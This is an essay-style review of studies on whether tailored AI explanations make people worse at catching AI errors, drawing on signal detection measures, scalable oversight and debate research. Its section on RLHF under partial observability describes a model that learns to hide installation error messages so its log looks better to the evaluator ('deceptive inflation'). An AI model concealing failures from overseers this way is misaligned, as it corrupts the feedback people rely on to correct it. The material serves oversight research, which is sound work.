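# Does tailoring explanations to an audience weaken its ability to catch errors?

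## What tailoring means and how catching errors is measured

A *tailored explanation* is one whose wording, detail or argument suits a particular reader. An AI system can explain its work briefly to someone in a hurry, without jargon to a layperson, or in clinical terms to a doctor. Tailored explanations are usually easier to read. Experimental results on whether they also make the AI's errors harder to notice seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

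Suppose the manager of a reading charity asks a model whether last year's programme raised pupils' test scores, and the model writes a short script to answer her. Of the 200 pupils who enrolled, 60 left before the final test. One line of the script deletes them, so the average gain of nine points describes only the 140 who stayed. If the pupils who left were the ones who struggled, the figure makes the programme look more effective than it was. The manager might receive the script with its output, where the row count drops from 200 to 140 between two lines. Or she might receive a friendly paragraph saying that pupils gained nine points, roughly what a good extra term brings, and that the charity can be proud. The script shows the deletion, but she does not read code, and the paragraph, which she can follow easily, doesn't mention it. It is hard to guess which version would make her more likely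 to reject the nine-point figure.

The script is *raw output*, what the model produced before anyone rewrote it for a reader. The term also covers a bare answer ("nine points") and a full proof or calculation. The manager is the *checker*, the person who must decide whether to accept the AI's answer.

### Kinds of tailoring, and what to compare them with

A *simplified* explanation leaves out steps, qualifications and technical terms. In the charity's case, it omits the deleted rows and everything else about the script. A *persuasive* explanation selects and orders its points to win the reader's agreement, for instance by opening with the gain and answering the most likely objection before the manager thinks of it. An *audience-matched* explanation uses the reader's vocabulary and ways of thinking, so a headteacher hears about reading ages and an accountant about cost per point. The friendly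 paragraph combines all three, as everyday chatbot answers can, and an experiment on such a combination cannot show which kind of tailoring caused any effect.

None of this requires a false sentence. A summary could truthfully state that pupils who finished the programme gained nine points, and a reader might still believe that the programme works for everyone who enrols. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that argue before a weaker judge, makes the general point that framing can shape how people interpret truthful evidence.

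What an experiment measures also depends on its comparison group. If that group works without AI, the experiment measures the combined value of the AI's answer and explanation. Comparing with people who see only the answer isolates what the explanation adds, and comparing with people who see the full working shows what the rewriting gained or lost. In the earlier studies that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, people with AI help generally did better than people without it. But where humans and AI were about equally good at the task, people who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's prediction. A meta-analysis cited by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to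 the predictions did not improve it further.

The comparison with no AI is nearly useless for studying hidden errors, since a person working alone has no AI answer to reject. The other two comparisons are relevant, but they could easily give different results. A bare "nine points" gives the manager nothing to inspect, so even a thin explanation might help her catch the mistake. The full script contains the mistake, though finding it takes effort. An explanation could therefore help her catch more errors than the bare answer would, but fewer than the full script would.

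### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of the checker's final decisions that are right. It counts both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The *error detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Accepting wrong AI answers is called *overreliance*, and rejecting right ones is called *underreliance*.

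The *error recovery rate* is stricter because it counts a wrong answer only if the checker both rejects it and replaces it with the right one. On a yes/no question the two rates are the same, because rejecting "yes" leaves only "no". On open-ended work they can differ. For example, the manager may sense that nine points is too good to be true but not know the real figure.

An error detection rate can fall because checkers have become readier to accept everything or because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often spot fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors see the faults as well as before but have raised their threshold for reporting one. Remedies aimed at the threshold therefore work, but they would fail if the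 inspectors had become worse at seeing faults.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates the two. Applied to a checker, the theory supposes that every AI answer leaves some impression of soundness. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The checker accepts whatever clears a threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. *Acceptance bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to people who accept or reject AI advice:

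d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. That position is the point with that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.98) about 2, and z(0.16) about −1. Spreadsheets can compute it, for example with NORM.S.INV in Excel. A percentage point changes z more near the extremes, so going from 84% to 98% raises z by about as much as going from 50% to 84%.

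A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell correct from incorrect. A negative c means the checker leans toward accepting, a positive c means the checker leans toward rejecting, and a c of 0 means the checker leans neither way.

Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows why accuracy alone doesn't measure how well people can tell two kinds of item apart. In a memory test where half the faces are old and half are new, one person correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old and 50% of the new. The first person's accuracy is 84% and the second's is 74%, so the first appears to have the better memory. But both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they distinguish old faces from new equally well and differ only in how willing they are to answer "old".

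### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A checker shown only the answers accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The same checker accepts 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones when the answers come with explanations.

| | Bare answers | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
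| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 76% |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| Accuracy if half the answers were wrong | 65% | 62.5% |

Accuracy rises by eight points while the number of errors caught drops by a third, so someone could correctly report from this one experiment either that explanations raised accuracy or that they hid errors. Discrimination has hardly changed (0.778 against 0.783 before rounding). The checker has become more willing to accept the AI's answers, which raises accuracy because the AI is right four times out of five.

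Explanations raise the checker's accuracy by 15 percentage points on right answers and lower it by 20 on wrong ones, so they raise overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If half the AI's answers were wrong, explanations would lower overall accuracy even though the checker's habits hadn't changed. A study's accuracy result therefore depends partly on the error rate its designers chose. A checker who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 80%, better than either column, but would catch no errors.

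Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right on 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw explanations. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and accuracy rose by about three points. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped participants tell the two apart.

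That does not prove that explanations had no effect on error detection. Only a quarter of the trials contained an error, and the 95% interval for the odds of overriding one runs from about 30% lower with explanations to 20% higher. Always accepting the AI's advice would also have scored 75%, higher than the average accuracy in any of the four experimental groups, which ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%. Mishra and colleagues connect their results to what earlier researchers named the blind-adherence paradox, in which anything that makes people follow a mostly correct AI more often will improve their score, whether or not they have understood anything.

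### Reading the measures across studies

Studies can use the same symbols for different quantities. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which a person's own judgment differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, people in those cases adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. The 80% rate is twice the override rate among the car buyers, but it doesn't show that people were twice as good at spotting AI errors, because it covers only those who had already reached the right answer on their own.

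Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the formulas in yet another way. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked unaided, some saw a bare AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with an explanation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with the unaided group, c was lower by 0.19 with the bare recommendation and by 0.34 with the explained one. More than half of the shift therefore appeared without any explanation. Without the bare-recommendation group, the whole shift would have looked like an effect of the explained advice. But a "hit" in this experiment means correctly reporting a theme, whatever the AI recommended, so c here measures readiness to report themes, which is at best indirect evidence about readiness to accept AI answers.

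The sign of c can also differ between papers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the AI's error as the signal the overseer has to detect. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative value now means a readiness to object. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula for c.

d′ is independent of bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, a change only in readiness to accept can look like a change in discrimination. Having few errors per person also causes problems. Each car buyer judged 16 listings, of which about four carried wrong advice. A person who accepts all four has a false acceptance rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers then pool participants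 or adjust the extreme rates (4 out of 4 becomes 3.5 out of 4). With so few errors per person, this adjustment can affect the result considerably, so small reported differences in d′ deserve some suspicion.

### Scalable oversight

Catching errors matters most when people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully judge unaided. Methods for doing this are called *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which refers to supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Supervision can take place while a model is in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer is then often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The charity manager is in this position. Supervision can also take place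 during training, where human verdicts serve as the reward that shapes the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the difficulty there as getting a reliable reward signal when supervision is scarce or the supervisors are less capable than the model. Researchers have tested several methods, including consultancy, in which one AI argues to a judge for a single answer that may be wrong, and debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

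Accuracy is a misleading measure in this setting. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show this with a mock protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore outscore any serious protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, even though it provides no oversight. Its accuracy would rise as the AI improved, but the judge would still miss the remaining errors, which are the ones an overseer is needed to catch.

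Their alternative is to compare the reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer with the reward it gets for arguing for the false one. If a judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference of the logarithms is about 0.29. A larger difference means a stronger incentive to be truthful. A shift in acceptance bias alone can weaken this incentive. Suppose a developer used the verdicts from the worked example as training reward. The model would be rewarded for 40% of its wrong answers when it gave bare answers and 60% when it gave explanations. The advantage of being right would shrink from 30 percentage points to 25, even though the checker's d′ would not change.

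## Theory: why a well-fitted explanation could help or hinder a checker

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI is a choice, though not always a conscious one. Researchers have often treated it instead as a built-in weakness: people avoid mental effort, an AI's answer anchors them, and the mere presence of an explanation makes them more trusting. In the paper's account, which comes from behavioural economics, accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, so a person decides whether avoiding some of its errors is worth the effort of solving the task alone or verifying the answer. For example, people rarely accept a suggested auto-reply when they write to their boss about something important, because checking is clearly worth the trouble. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes engaging with the task easier, and otherwise make little difference.

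### A rule for when people check

A rough rule, simpler than anything in the paper itself, puts the idea in one line. A person checks an answer if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance of an error as the person sees it, q is the chance that checking would find the error, L is the loss from accepting it, and c is the effort of checking. (This c has nothing to do with the c that stands for acceptance bias in signal detection theory.)

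Suppose acting on a wrong figure would cost the reading charity £1,000. The manager cannot read code, so checking the script alone means paying a programmer £60 for an even chance of spotting the deleted pupils. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| What the manager receives | p | q | c | p × q × L | Does she check? | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script alone | 10% | 50% | £60 | £50 | No | None |
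| The script and a plain note that it drops 60 pupils | 10% | 90% | £10 | £90 | Yes | 90% |
| The same note after a reassuring introduction | 1% | 90% | £10 | £9 | No | None |
| A friendly paragraph that omits the 60 pupils | 10% | 5% | £3 | £5 | Yes | 5% |

The plain note is a tailored explanation at its best. It reduces the effort and puts the faulty step in front of her, in words she understands. The reassuring introduction removes no information, but it lowers p so far that she does not look. Part of such a drop may come from ease of reading, since people can take it as a sign that a text is true. She does check the friendly paragraph, reading it attentively and thinking about it, but there is almost nothing in it for her to find. She may not realise this, because a clear paragraph feels like something she can judge.

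These routes affect the measures differently. Reassurance might lead a reader to accept an answer on less evidence even though she checks it just as closely, which changes only acceptance bias. If reassurance stops her from examining the script, discrimination falls too, because she can't use the script to tell right answers from wrong ones. Omitting the faulty step reduces discrimination no matter how suspicious she is.

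A low p can be correct. If the model really errs once in a hundred times, the manager is right not to spend £10 looking for an expected saving of £9. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a formal model of the time AI saves, people likewise spend less time checking when they believe there is less error. The paper predicts that once an AI is accurate enough, further improvement will not reduce the number of errors that well-calibrated workers miss, because they will check less.

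Beliefs also change with experience. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who repeatedly choose between working alone, using AI and checking its output, and using AI without checking. The simulated people learn less when they use AI without checking, and they remember the results as better than they were. Someone who stops checking is therefore less likely to discover that they should resume.

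### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

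The first study varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no notable difference in easy ones. That fits the account, since an easy maze takes about as little effort to solve as to check. In medium mazes, the estimated effect was also a reduction, but the interval included zero.

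In the second study, some participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlight. Both formats contained the same route and the same illegal step, but written directions are tedious to follow across a maze. People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlight, in both medium and hard mazes, and the directions were no better than no explanation. This is good evidence that form alone can affect error detection, and that a form suited to the reader can improve it. But the highlight kept every step of the path, while a simplified explanation usually leaves some out.

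An exploratory third study made the errors even easier to see. In one version the highlight stopped at the wall, and in another it turned blue past the wall. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. This probably wouldn't carry over to real systems, because an AI that could reliably colour its own mistakes could also correct them.

The last two studies examined benefits. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, as a larger L should. Participants were also willing to give up pay for explanations, and gave up more when the maze was harder or when the explanation was a highlight rather than written directions.

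The studies provide little evidence about p, because the researchers deliberately tried to limit the effect of trust. They gave the AI no name or personality, called its answers "suggestions", did not state its accuracy, and gave no feedback during the main task. A friendly explanation written for a particular reader encourages trust. Before the maze studies, the team had preregistered two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped both early when the predicted effects did not appear to be large. They suspect that even the five-paragraph version was too easy, and many participants did report skimming for key words. That is plausible, but the supporting evidence still comes from a visual puzzle adopted after a text task had failed, and most tailored explanations are text.

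### Hard to solve and hard to judge

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the reverse of the maze result. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon, physician or professor. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. These explanations reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder. The researchers had expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

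"Difficulty" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes longer to solve, but it has one clear solution, and a line through a wall is wrong in a maze of any size. Zhang and colleagues measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several answers seem plausible. The highlighted word "patients", for example, fits a physician, a surgeon and a psychologist, so the reader learns little about which is right. In terms of the rule, a harder maze takes more effort to solve while the highlight keeps c low and q high, whereas a harder biography lowers q and the highlights don't restore it.

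The evidence is not strong. The effect of the highlights varied significantly with difficulty for agreement with wrong suggestions (p = 0.039), but not for whether participants chose the right profession (p = 0.118). Seeing a wrong suggestion made people more likely to choose it at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights. On the easy biographies, most people already favoured a single answer, and the researchers had picked AI errors that most pre-study volunteers disagreed with. The highlights may therefore have helped people keep an opinion they already held rather than discover an error.

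The charity manager's problem has elements of both. If she is told that the script dropped 60 pupils, she can understand that without any programming skill. But she also needs to realise that pupils who leave may differ from pupils who stay, so a note that only mentions the deletion might not be enough for her, though it would be for a statistician.

### Does an explanation have to make the answer verifiable?

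Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to the certificate in a hard computational problem. Finding a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two neighbours match can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. A highlighted path through a maze is also easy to check, although finding that the path is illegal does not prove that no legal path exists.

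On this view, whether an explanation helps a checker depends on the question as much as on the style of explanation. If an AI answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlight can be accurate and the label still wrong, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A small change to a question can also make an accurate explanation insufficient for checking the answer. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI must say which is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the path to the chosen exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. A writer who simplifies for a busy reader would probably cut the other two paths.

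Fok and Weld support the claim with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those 24, people with AI help did not outperform the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people with AI help outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and one of the five successes comes from the maze work. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also not the same as catching more errors.

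An explanation can help a checker even if it doesn't let them verify the answer. If a program that detects lung cancer highlights a smudge outside the lung, a doctor can see that something has gone wrong. Fok and Weld accept that this happens but think it is rare, because an AI often errs for a reason that sounds credible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the smudge may be wrong. The smudge should make the doctor more doubtful of the diagnosis, but the doctor still has to read the scan.

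People who see explanations over many cases can also learn where a system tends to fail. A user who learns that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and scrutinise its all-clears. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes this ability to predict what a model will do from the ability to judge whether a particular answer is correct. Developers and auditors may care more about the first, but someone deciding on a single answer needs the second.

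These examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that an explanation helps a checker catch an error if it supplies evidence about that answer, even if the evidence is inconclusive. Fok and Weld themselves expect that highlighting 90% of a maze path would help. But the theory risks being circular. Fok and Weld classify highlighted words as explanations that do not allow verification, yet highlighted words reduced overreliance for the easy biographies in Zhang and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because readers who know the answer can verify it. If checkability depends on the reader and the question as well as the text, researchers need to measure it before they see who caught the errors, because otherwise they could make the theory fit any result.

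Verifiability is also separate from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. A large model's complete numerical weights are faithful, but a person with little time can't use them. A post-hoc explanation, written after the answer was fixed, may misdescribe how the model reached it and still contain a proof that anyone can follow. So departing from the model's own process does not by itself make a tailored explanation worse for catching errors. It becomes worse if it leaves out the part that would have exposed the mistake.

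### Optimising for someone who sees only part of the work

So far the explanation has been fixed, but training can change it when human verdicts serve as the reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what the model did.

They compare two averages for any *policy*, meaning any way the model might behave. One, J, is the true value of the results. The other, J_obs, is the value that the evaluator would assign after seeing a partial record and guessing the rest. The *overestimation error* is the average amount by which the evaluator's guess exceeds the truth, counting zero whenever it does not. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. It follows that

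J_obs − J = overestimation error − underestimation error

Standard RLHF, with unlimited data, finds the policy with the highest J_obs. If neither this policy nor the truly best one is best by the other's standard, moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J. The gap between them therefore grows, which requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both. Lang and colleagues define two corresponding failures, here measured against the truly best policy as the reference. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the evaluator. This does not require any intention to mislead. In *overjustification*, a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur, provided that the same events always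 produce the same record.

In their example of deceptive inflation, a model installs software while an evaluator reads the log. Installing some drivers earns 1 point. Installing a second package adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The model can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point. The log then looks the same as if the model had installed the drivers and stopped. Suppose the second installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about it thinks the model is equally likely to have stopped or hidden a failure. She values that log at −2, midway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. She values a failure she can see at −4. On average, hiding errors therefore appears to earn 4.5 points and reporting them 3.5, although hiding them really earns 3. In a simulation with these odds, RLHF produced the policy that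 hides errors.

This evaluator is already quite suspicious. With these values, honest reporting earns more than silence only if she is more than 83% sure that silence hides a failure. If she thought a hidden failure was no worse than an open one, no suspicion short of certainty would be enough.

Overjustification results from the opposite attitude. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the model can switch on a long log that the user does not want. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1, the log takes 1 point off a success, and the odds of success are again even. The quiet installation is then worth 2 points on average and the verbose one 1.5. But an evaluator who thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success would value the quiet one at −0.25, so training favours the verbose one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student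 who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. More detail is therefore not always the safe choice, even if it informs the evaluator.

The friendly paragraph about nine points resembles the silent log, but the theorem does not quite cover it. Lang and colleagues assume that the record depends only on what happened, and they explicitly set aside the case where the AI reports its own results. A model that writes its own summary has more freedom over what the reader sees, which seems likely to make the problem worse. The theorem also does not establish how large the effect would be in practice, or which of the two failures would dominate. It assumes an evaluator who calculates expected values sensibly, which the researchers regard as optimistic. The problem disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the model behaves,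 because she could correctly allow for the missing information.

### What experiments could decide

The time people take doesn't show whether tailoring helps. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that outputs that are easier to verify will reduce both missed errors and total time, but that unearned trust will also make work faster while making it worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a source document, and some also had retrieved passages or a model-written explanation. Both aids made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy, but the explanations increased reliance on the AI, while the passages reduced it.

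Changing the stakes is a more informative test. If readers miss errors because a tailored explanation makes them complacent, a large bonus for correct answers should help them catch many of those errors, as it did in the mazes. Telling them the model's true error rate should also help. Neither would help much if the explanation omits the faulty step, because even a careful, suspicious reader would have nothing to find. Experimenters could also vary only the tone while keeping the evidence constant, or remove a single step without changing the tone.

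An explanation that contains any usable evidence should help a checker more than a bare answer would, unless its reassurance outweighs that evidence. Whether it helps more than the full working should depend on the reader. The plain note should help the manager. A programmer already has the evidence in the script, so the note can only save her effort, and a version that doesn't mention the deletion could leave her worse off than the script alone.

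If training on human approval raises a model's approval rate while its share of right answers stays the same, evaluators must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. An increase in the false acceptance rate would be the sign of deceptive inflation. That increase should be smaller when evaluators can see everything the model did and have the time and skill to judge it.

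## Experiments that compare bare AI answers with explained ones

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. AI explanations at that time were typically highlighted words or importance scores. Language models write fluent prose, which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested on 308 people in 2025, using general-knowledge questions. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), that study found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

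The selective effect of sources and inconsistencies is easy to interpret. A source gives the reader somewhere to check, and an inconsistency means that something in the text is false. The effect of the explanations is harder to interpret, because an increase on both kinds of answer does not show whether readers' ability to tell them apart changed. Newer studies report enough detail to judge this, at least roughly.

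### What a bare answer already does

A bare AI answer already affects people's judgment before any explanation is added. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and let people decline to answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% when AI was available, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Both fell whether people requested the advice or it simply appeared on the screen.

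Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made people seek and follow the advice less, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Since the AI was never right, the experiment can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong. It does mean that when people miss similar numbers of errors with explained and bare answers, they may be missing many in both cases.

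### Advice in several parts

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's assessment, with no sign that they got better at telling correct assessments from wrong ones. The experiment also varied how much of the assessment people saw. Half the participants saw only an overall verdict on the asking price. The other half also saw a verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on specifications such as mileage and registration year.

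Showing the parts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. These rates give a d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) of 0.31 without the parts and 0.30 with them, while c (the bias toward accepting or rejecting advice) moves from −0.36 to −0.51. The change is therefore almost entirely a greater tendency to accept advice. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, accuracy still rose by about two points, though not significantly.

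The shift came from listings where the photo verdict and the specification verdict agreed. On those, people who saw the two verdicts accepted 80.0% of correct advice, up from 70.8%, and overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. On listings where the verdicts conflicted, behaviour hardly changed. But agreement did not indicate that the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

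Treating the verdicts' agreement as confirmation would make sense if they were independent, but both came from the same model. The charity manager could make the same mistake if she read that pupils had gained nine points and that each point had cost the charity very little. The two statements would seem to support each other, but both would depend on the same deletion of 60 pupils from the data.

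It is less clear why people ignored the conflicts, given that inconsistencies made Kim and colleagues' participants more careful. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what a conflict meant. Each explanation covered only its own part of the evidence, and none dealt with the disagreement. Participants also received no feedback, so they couldn't learn whether conflicts were worth attention. In a system where conflicts do predict errors, people might learn to use them.

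The researchers also argue that their displays described how the system reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. They cite an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors. Seeing more of the AI's working, even unsimplified, therefore does not necessarily help a checker.

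### The same content as colours, bars or text

People can respond to an explanation without reading much of it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. The AI was right about 73% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

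In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention test, and 87% of the people tested missed it. The instruction appeared on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so this result is less worrying than it looks. But people generally took only about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them. They are therefore likely to read an explanation most quickly when they have made the same mistake as the AI.

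When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong. Text explanations largely erased that difference for people with no previous experience of AI, who switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

This is suggestive evidence that prose can sway inexperienced readers almost regardless of whether the AI is right. But the analysis was exploratory, and the split by correctness is descriptive. Spillner and colleagues also tested text and bar charts in a later round than the other two displays, and that round used a real model instead of the first round's simulated AI. That change could account for some of the difference between text and no explanation.

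iStart's news report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a comparable result from a more realistic task, in which evaluators screened real submissions to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. Recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Narrative explanations made them follow the AI more often and challenge its mistakes less often, without improving decisions.

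The interpretation of this result depends on how accurate the AI was. If it was usually right, people's greater readiness to accept its answers should by itself have improved their decisions, so the lack of improvement would suggest they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it was often wrong, their greater readiness to accept its answers would be enough to explain the result. A news summary also deserves less weight than a research paper that reports its rates and tests.

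### Exam questions that readers cannot solve

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on one task. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants could follow an argument about such a problem but usually couldn't solve it themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. Four of the answers were wrong, and each correct judgment earned 25 cents.

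The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw its *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before answering, which may not show how it computed the answer. A third group saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations written by another model. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

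The design therefore allows comparisons with both the bare answer and the trace, which is a form of raw output. The last two columns below come from applying the signal detection formulas to the reported acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
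| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw traces accepted right answers 15 points more often than people who saw bare answers, but accepted wrong answers no more often. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. These figures do not fit well with the abstract, which describes traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance regardless of correctness.

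If traces had only shifted people's bias toward accepting answers, leaving d′ at 0.16, people who accepted 75% of the right answers would also have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. They actually accepted 54%. For arguments on one side, the same calculation gives about 69% of wrong answers accepted, and the actual figure was 58%.

The paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the bare answer. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure the bare answer had the highest false trust, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided arguments and 41.9% for traces. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the high baseline in a footnote and attribute it to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is a reason to think the explanations did inform them.

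Compared with the bare answer, the summaries led people to accept more right answers, by 6 points, and reject more wrong ones, by 3 points. This contradicts another claim, that only the two-sided arguments did both. Traces had the highest d′ of all. Another set of results in the paper has slightly different rates but the same ranking.

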